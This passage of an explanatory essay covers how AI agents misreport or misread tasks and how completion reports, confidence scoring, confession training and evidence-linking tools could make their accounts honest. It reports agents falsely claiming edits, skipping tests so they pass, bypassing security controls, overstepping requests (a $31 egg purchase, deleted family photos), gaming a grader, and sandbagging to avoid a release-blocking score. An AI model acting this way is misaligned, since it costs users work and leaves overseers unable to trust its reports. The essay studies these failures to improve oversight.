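When an office worker asks an AI system for a document, someone else often has to deal with the document's flaws. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't meaningfully advance the task. They write, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". BetterUp is a leadership coaching platform, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

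BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, and *Harvard Business Review* published the results that September. In the survey, 40% of workers said they had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time.

Workslop overlaps with wrong-goal work but is much broader, because a report that looks finished can answer the wrong question or answer the right one with empty phrases. The survey also covers AI-generated content in general, not just the work of agents. Respondents could report only the workslop they recognised, and the clinic manager who received the misleading 19-day average would have counted it as good work.

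BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The second figure follows from the first:

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* describes the $186 as a cost "per employee". The figure can't apply to every employee, because the total would then be $22.3 million.

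The $186 is harder to trace, because neither summary gives the hourly cost of an employee's time or the number of incidents in a month. But we can work out which combinations would produce it:

| Incidents per month | Hours lost per month | Hourly cost that gives $186 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | $96 |
| 2 | 3.9 | $48 |
| 3 | 5.8 | $32 |

The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop. This is hard to reconcile with the previous result. If 60% of people received none, workslop would have to make up an average of 38.5% of the work the other 40% received. Someone with three incidents a month would then receive only about eight pieces of work a month. The 15.4% may be an average among affected people only, or people may be bad at estimating such percentages.

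Even if the $9 million is right, it is a gross cost, not the amount by which AI makes a company worse off. It doesn't subtract the time AI saves the sender. If the sender saves three hours and a colleague loses two, the company gains an hour, although the colleague has good reason to complain. The calculation also doesn't subtract the time people would have lost to bad work written without AI.

BetterUp calls the estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships, staff turnover and lost trust. The document ends with an advertisement for BetterUp's platform, so the company has an interest in a high estimate. The omitted harms may still be real. After receiving workslop, 42% of people saw the sender as less trustworthy, and 32% were reluctant to work with the sender again. Someone who forwards an agent's false report to a colleague could lose that colleague's trust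 in the same way, even if they believed the report.

### Complaints on Reddit

People also describe their trouble with agents unprompted. Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums about AI tools. They looked for what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations, even if the task succeeds.

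The researchers developed a list of 23 categories and had a language model apply it to every post. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table shows some of the categories.

| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan or expected procedure | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
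| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was complete | 4.5% |
| Made a plan that differed from what the user wanted | 1.8% |

In one of the posts about misreported actions, a user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The researchers used a language model to write a short scenario, based on real posts, that shows how such a discovery can create more work. In it, an agent reports that it has created a file and updated three others, but the new file is empty and the others haven't changed. The user redoes the work by hand and then rechecks every other success message from the session, so the true reports now take as much checking as the false ones.

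The table has no separate category for wrong-goal work. The closest is probably the last row, which includes plans that reframe the goal and plans that are just too complicated. Its share of 1.8% is far below the 27% of episodes that Tang and colleagues labelled as misread intent. One reason is that some misunderstandings probably fall under ignored instructions or departures from the expected procedure. Another is that a developer who gets infinite scroll instead of page links will complain to the agent, but may not think it worth a post on Reddit.

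### Why posts and memories don't measure frequency

The model detected a description of a failure in only 2.7% of the posts. This isn't the rate at which agents fail at tasks, because many posts weren't about a particular task and the model missed some failures. In a validation sample of 95 posts, it found about two-thirds of the failures that human readers identified. It may have found a smaller share in the full collection, because most posts in the sample were ones it had already flagged.

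The larger problem is that people choose what to post. One user reported that an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times. That makes a better story than an agent that skipped a file without reporting it, and the user was much more likely to notice it.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well users recall agents' failures. They asked their 73 survey participants to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories of failure. The researchers then showed each participant descriptions and scenarios for five categories and asked whether they had experienced such failures. This time, participants reported failures in all 23 categories. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

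Across the categories, the share of people who recognised a failure from a scenario was almost uncorrelated with the number who recalled it unprompted (−0.06) and with the frequency of Reddit posts about it (0.03). A team that used unprompted recall or Reddit posts to decide which failures to fix first could therefore choose badly.

The scenarios are a better memory aid, but they don't measure frequency precisely either. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. If 8 out of 16 have experienced a failure, the true share among similar users could be from about 25% to 75%. This noise also pushes correlations towards zero, so posts and memories may be somewhat more informative than they appear. The question also doesn't distinguish someone who has experienced a failure once from someone who experiences it every day.

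Even when prompted with a scenario, people can't recall a failure they never noticed. Only 4 of 17 participants reported experiencing "deceptive optimization", for example when an agent told to make failing tests pass skips them instead. The number may be low because agents rarely do this or because users rarely notice when they do.

### Are the serious failures harder to notice?

The same participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61. The failures they rated both serious and hard to notice included misreported actions and cases where an agent bypassed a security control.

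If this is right, the errors that users complain about most may not be the ones that harm them most. But people may also, reasonably, have rated some failures as more serious because they would be hard to notice. In that case, the correlation is weaker evidence of which mistakes agents hide and stronger evidence of how people think of hidden mistakes.

Experience could also explain part of the correlation. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Categories that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to look more serious and harder to notice. For example, only 1 of 14 people had experienced an agent exposing private information, one of the two categories rated most serious. People who say they have experienced a failure must also have noticed it, so their ratings may overstate how easy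 it is to notice.

The seriousness ratings don't measure the burden on users well. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. They no longer trust the agent's summary and now check the changes themselves before accepting them, which takes time on every task.

### Errors that reached the incident databases

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* analyses 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections based largely on media reports. Its broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants. The paper sorts the incidents into 12 types of failure and records whether a person took part at each step or the agent worked largely on its own.

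In 152 of the incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later work. One was the AI-assisted report mentioned earlier, which the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000. An outside academic found its errors, which included invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment and were not apparent from the way the report looked.

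When agents work more independently, an error can also pass through several steps before anyone sees a result. Lovable, a service that builds applications from users' descriptions, generated a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught this. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

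Undetected errors appeared in 25% of the incidents where people took part at each step and in 16% of those where agents worked largely on their own. This is weak evidence that errors are easier to spot when agents are more independent. Journalists may be more likely to cover an agent that deletes a company's database than one that writes a false sentence in a report. The incidents with more independent agents also come mostly from later years, when the products were different.

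The databases can't show how many errors escape notice altogether, because somebody eventually detected and reported all 152 of the "undetected" errors. The study's search also missed some reported cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two databases would contain about 230 more.

The most common type of failure, with 261 incidents, was an agent doing more than the user had asked for or expected. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Someone else asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The paper says the agent had misread an ordinary request in many incidents, but gives no figure.

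Users could notice and report these mistakes because one left a charge on a credit card and the other a missing folder. The clinic's wrong waiting time led a manager not to hire a therapist, so the job was never advertised. An incident database is much less likely to record that mistake, because it left no such visible sign.

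## What an honest completion report would have to say

The clinic manager might have caught the wrong waiting time on 2 March if the agent's report had included one more sentence: "This average covers only patients who had a first appointment in February, so it leaves out everyone still waiting." The agent could have written that without suspecting a mistake, because it only had to describe its calculation in enough detail for her to compare it with her question.

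### Three questions behind "done"

A user who reads "done" may take it as the answer to three questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | What can settle it | Answer for the memes page |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do what it reports? | The trace | Yes, as far as the log shows |
| Does the result work? | Tests and the final state of the system | Apparently yes |
| Is it what the user wanted? | Usually only the user | No |

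A single percentage can blur these questions too. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of having read a request rightly and, if it has, a 92% chance of doing the work correctly. The chance that the user gets what they wanted is

0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69.

An agent's reported 92% confidence may be accurate for the code, but a user who applies it to the whole job will expect 8 failures in 100 when the actual number is 31.

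"All tests pass" is evidence only about the 92%. If the tests raise that figure to 98%, the overall chance rises from 69% to about 74%. If the user instead confirms the agent's reading of the request, raising the 75% to 97%, the overall chance rises to 89%. The report that tests pass is not evidence if the agent never ran them, so the trace is still needed to check that it did.

Even an accurate 69% would leave the user unsure what to do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent looking for a shirt. The agent might have low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size or colour. More careful searching would help it choose between similar shirts, but only the user can supply those missing details.

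### What the report needs

An honest report would contain five things:

1. the reading of the task that the agent acted on
2. the main alternative it rejected, if it saw one
3. what it checked, and how
4. what it did not check
5. the one thing the user should look at first

The agent's last message about the memes page could then have looked like this. The checks are invented, because the published log doesn't show what the agent tested.

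> I took "paginate" to mean that more memes load as the visitor scrolls down. The main alternative was separate pages with numbered links. I scrolled through three batches in a desktop browser, and each one loaded. I did not test it on a phone or a slow connection. If you expected separate pages, I built the wrong thing, so it would help if you scrolled through the page first.

The real message used the developer's own word, "pagination", for something else. A report that just repeats the request ("I added pagination") is even less useful, because it fits every reading of the request. The agent should describe what the user will see, or give an example. For Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4" would show in one line how the agent read the request, even to someone who can't read code.

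An honest report would also have to include a suggestion about where to look first, because users have little time and may spend it on the wrong check. The agent can identify which of its decisions would change the result most.

Asking for these items doesn't guarantee honest answers. The OverclaimBench prompts included an instruction to describe the scope of the review, and Smyth and colleagues still found that most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Mittal and colleagues point out that when someone delegates a loosely worded task, the agent decides how to interpret it, do it and report it. A template changes only the report's format, so developers also need ways to make its contents true.

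### Scoring stated confidence

If a report includes a probability, a grader who learns the outcome can score that probability. The Brier rule sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.7. An agent that states 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Its expected penalty is

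0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If it states 0.95 instead, success costs it almost nothing, but failure costs it 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The expected penalty rises to

0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.27.

In general, an agent that states s when the true chance is p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

Choosing a different s changes only the squared gap between s and the true chance, so the agent does best by stating its true chance. Many simpler rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the unsquared gap between the stated chance and the outcome. An agent with a true chance of 0.7 would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. Training on that rule would teach an agent to claim certainty whenever success was more likely than not.

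The Brier rule also rewards an agent for knowing which of its results are doubtful. Suppose half of its tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%. If the agent states 0.7 every time, its average penalty is 0.21. If it states 0.9 for the easier tasks and 0.5 for the harder ones, its average penalty is 0.09 on the easier tasks and 0.25 on the harder ones, or 0.17 overall. The separate estimates are also much more useful to someone deciding which results to check.

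### Why confidence about the goal is harder to train

A developer has to know the outcomes to train an agent with this rule. For code, a computer can find these by running hidden tests on thousands of attempts overnight. But somebody has to know what the user meant to score an agent's confidence that it understood a request correctly.

Users' reactions are a poor substitute. Suppose an agent misreads 25% of requests and users object to half of those misreadings. The log then contains objections to only 12.5% of requests. If a developer treats all the remaining requests as successes, an agent trained with the Brier rule will learn to state an 87.5% chance of success when its true chance is 75%. The rule is working correctly, since the agent has learned the recorded rate exactly. But the agent will become more confident as users notice fewer misreadings.

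Researchers can create an ambiguous request by deleting part of a complete one, so that they know what is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition* describes shopping tasks without the colour or material, and household tasks such as "put a mug somewhere". Training with ambiguous requests seems to help models decide when to ask for clarification. The paper cites SAGE-Agent, in which training raised a small model's accuracy at this from 36.5% to 65.2%.

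An agent could learn to spot such deletions and still miss the ambiguity in "could we paginate?", where nothing appears to be missing. Gregory Matsnev, who wrote the paper, recommends that future tests use ambiguity that arose naturally. Somebody would then have to ask the people who made the requests what they meant, which is slower and more expensive than running tests.

### Training a model to confess

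OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model's account of its work separately from the work. After answering, the model is prompted for a second output, the "confession", in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgments. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it gained by cheating and earn more for admitting it.

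Giving a confession report its own score addresses a problem that Smyth and colleagues describe in ordinary training. Developers often give a whole run a single score at the end, so a misleading report can earn the same reward as the good work it accompanies.

The confession grader can make mistakes too, so a model might still learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessing honestly will usually be easier than deceiving the grader. If a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader, cheating earns more reward on average. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so. Confessing honestly earns more reward than lying if the confession grader accepts honest confessions more than half of the time and false ones only half of the time.

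OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, and a deliberately weak grader. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader wrongly accepted them. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until they covered nearly all of its failures.

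Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of the times it broke one, but if it broke them in only a tenth, that rate rises to 44%. The 4.4% average could therefore come from a very candid model or from one that seldom had anything to confess.

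OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it means confessions work worst when the agent has misread its goal. For example, a confession about the memes page might list "add pagination" as an objective and mark it as met.

The format could still help, because it includes implicit instructions and ambiguities. If the model listed "load more memes when the visitor scrolls" as its objective, the developer could see the misreading even though the model marked the objective as met. But OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. The developer would benefit only if the product showed them the confession, since the model could still report "done" in its main answer.

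Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model more often admitted that this had made it fail an objective. The result was reversed in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, in this case to avoid a score that would stop the model's release. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't give the reason. The researchers also warn that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

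*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* argues that a grader can easily verify an admission of a specific fault. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that a confession amounting to "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the original work. The objection is strongest when the agent did the wrong task, because there may be no admission to verify. The grader could reject "I met the objective" only if it knew that the objective was wrong.

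### Tying each claim to its evidence

A report can also show the evidence for each claim, so that the reader doesn't have to trust the agent's account, which can be wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed. In 35 of them the agent finished with a final report, and in all 35 reports it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three of the 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its checks but blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test.

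*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and keeps the original record of its messages, commands and results. A second AI agent then groups these records into steps and links the steps with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report, follow the links back to a file or a test result, and open the original record.

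In one example, an agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits certain points in a given order. The agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the map showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see which behaviours "the tests pass" referred to.

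The links are only as reliable as the agent that draws them, and Kim and colleagues describe the map as an aid, not a source of truth. They present two examples and don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with the map. People can also misread good evidence, as some participants in the Python experiment did when their own test exposed a defect.

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a similar record to the agent itself. Each of their 215 research questions had at least three separate conditions for the answer to meet. After every search, a language model updated a list showing which conditions had supporting evidence for each possible answer, and the agent saw this list before its next step. They called an answer "underverified" if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one condition.

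| Agent | Correct answers, without and with the list | Underverified answers, without and with the list |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |

The strongest agent gained the least from the list. Making gpt-oss-120b search for longer without the list reduced its underverified answers to 52.9%, nearly as far as the list did, but this took about 27 extra steps per question and raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The list seems to have helped mainly by showing the agent when to give up on a wrong candidate and try another.

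The improvement in verification may also look larger than it was. The same model kept the list for gpt-oss-120b and later judged whether each answer had enough evidence, so the agent was working from a list kept by its judge. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the judgments in a sample, which makes this less worrying. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 graded the answers.

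*StructAgent* (2026) treats an agent's claim to be done as a proposal that another part of the system, the checker, can reject. In its example, an agent had to list the host cities of three conferences over seven years, 21 cities in total. It claimed to have finished after 8, and the checker kept the task open until all 21 were listed.

All these methods check the work against a list of requirements that a model usually derives from the request, so the list can repeat a misreading. Ko and colleagues used questions whose conditions anyone could identify from the text, so their results don't show how well such a list works when the model has misread the request. Showing the list to the user would give them a chance to correct it.

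### What reporting uncertainty costs

Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition* tested whether agents can report doubt about the request separately from confidence in their next action. At every step, the agent rated its doubt about the request from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent had to ask for clarification if the rating was 0.5 or higher. Five models did about 100 tasks on each of five benchmarks, and on two of them half the requests had something missing.

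The separate rating made agents better at choosing which requests to ask about. The study measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. Agents that reported a single confidence averaged 0.39 on the household tasks and 0.18 on the shopping tasks. With the separate rating, the averages rose to 0.68 and 0.46. Some of the improvement may come from the longer instructions, which told the agent to be "meticulous" about anything the user had left open.

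GPT-5.1 was much better at judging when to ask for missing information on the household tasks than on the shopping tasks. On the household tasks, it asked about roughly 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. On the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions were about complete requests.

The extra reporting went with slightly lower success:

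| What the agent reported at each step | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Confidence in its action | 28.6% |
| The same, with earlier confidence reports kept in view | 27.8% |
| The same, plus doubt about the request | 27.0% |

Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". In some of the failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete and hardly explained its next action. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of realistic web tasks but rose slightly on the ordinary household tasks, from 57.5% to 58.9%.

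The overall drop of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Each percentage comes from roughly 2,500 runs, with one run per task. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages would be about 1.3 points. All three groups also reported some kind of confidence, so the study can't show what agents lose by reporting confidence at all.

In the experiment, the agent had to give ratings at every step, while it still needed its attention for the task. A completion report should distract it less, because the agent writes it once, after the work. But by then the agent may already have spent an hour on the wrong thing.

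### Ask first or report afterwards

An agent that checks its interpretation with the user before starting would catch a misreading sooner, but answering questions also takes the user's time. Suppose that answering a question takes the user 2 minutes, while redoing the work after a misreading takes 20. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a misreading is above 10%. At 25%, going ahead without asking would lose the user an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 5%, the average loss is 1 minute, so the agent should do the work and state its interpretation in the report.

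This assumes that the user notices the misreading in the report and that the work is easy to undo. An agent about to delete a folder of family photographs should ask first, even if it thinks a misunderstanding is unlikely.

OpenAI's published rules for its models take a similar approach. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misunderstanding the goal from making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. To limit the harm from mistakes, it should express uncertainty and control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects. An agent that does this makes choices for the user, so its report needs to state those choices.

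*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, treats honesty as part of being ethical and generally ranks being ethical above being helpful when the two conflict. By that standard, an agent shouldn't hide the fact that it left a file unchecked to make its report more satisfying. The constitution also warns against "watered-down" and "hedge-everything" help, so a report full of vague caveats wouldn't meet the standard either.

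These documents describe what the companies want, and models can fall short of it, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge about Claude. Tests like OverclaimBench are much better evidence of what a model's reports are like.

### Will anyone read the caveats?

People soon learn to skip a warning that appears on every report. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of 100 requests. If it adds "please check that this is what you wanted" to all 100 reports, the user can't tell which 10 to check. If it adds the warning to only 20 reports, including 8 of the 10 for misread requests, a report with the warning has a 40% chance of describing the wrong task, and a report without it has a 2.5% chance. The user can then find most of the misreadings by checking 20 results closely.

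Agents may not be able to choose so well. GPT-5.1's questions on the shopping tasks were a worse guide than asking at random. Until agents improve, they may do better to state their interpretation of the task in every report and save warnings for specific doubts. A sentence such as "I averaged the patients seen in February" differs from task to task, so readers have less reason to skip it than a standard disclaimer.

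It is harder to say whether readers would act on an assumption stated in the report. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came close to testing this, but their list of assumptions didn't help participants recognise more wrong answers, perhaps because the green ticks shown with it reassured them. An honest report should therefore avoid anything that looks like a guarantee that the work is correct, and put the most important assumption where the reader will see it first.

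Longer reports also take longer to review. The rewritten message about the memes page has about 75 words and takes around 20 seconds to read, or 33 minutes for 100 tasks. In the earlier invented example, catching an error saved 280 minutes, so catching one more misreading in 100 tasks would save far more time than the reading takes.

Reading a three-minute report for each of 100 tasks would take 300 minutes, and the reports would have to help the reader catch at least two more mistakes to justify that time. The agent can keep each report short by leaving out routine details and linking to the evidence, as LEDGER does. It shouldn't drop the conditions on a claim, since programmers in one experiment judged code statements less well when the explanations left something out.

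### When the agent is certain

An agent that doesn't know it has misread a request can't warn the user about it. It probably can't name another reading either, because it never considered one. Scoring its confidence won't help with that particular request, and if the agent is asked to report its own mistakes, it will sincerely give a wrong answer.

An agent that has misread a request can still state what it did. If it also writes down what it took the request to mean, the user can compare that with what they meant and find the mismatch. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions for the same reason. A pilot who misheard the altitude may be completely sure of it, but the controller can hear that the number is wrong.

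This is why agents should state their interpretation in every report, even when they see no ambiguity. If they stated it only when unsure, they would leave it out when they had confidently misread the task. In the data-science tasks of Stoisser and colleagues, a user who knew which column held the bike rentals could have checked the agent's choice from the sentence "I predicted val_1", even if the agent hadn't noticed the decoy.

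The method fails if the agent describes its work in the user's words, as it did on the memes page. One possible remedy is to have a separate model that hasn't seen the request describe what the finished work does. That model wouldn't have the user's word "pagination" to repeat, so it would probably write that more memes appear as the visitor scrolls.

It also fails for unstated assumptions. The agent that priced the aquarium passes assumed the family lived outside Washington State. A report could describe the calculation correctly and still leave that out, because an agent makes many assumptions in any task and can't list them all. A worked example helps with some of these, and so does stating who or what the result applies to, such as "for a family that doesn't live in Washington". A parent in Seattle would notice that line even if they had never heard of the resident discount.
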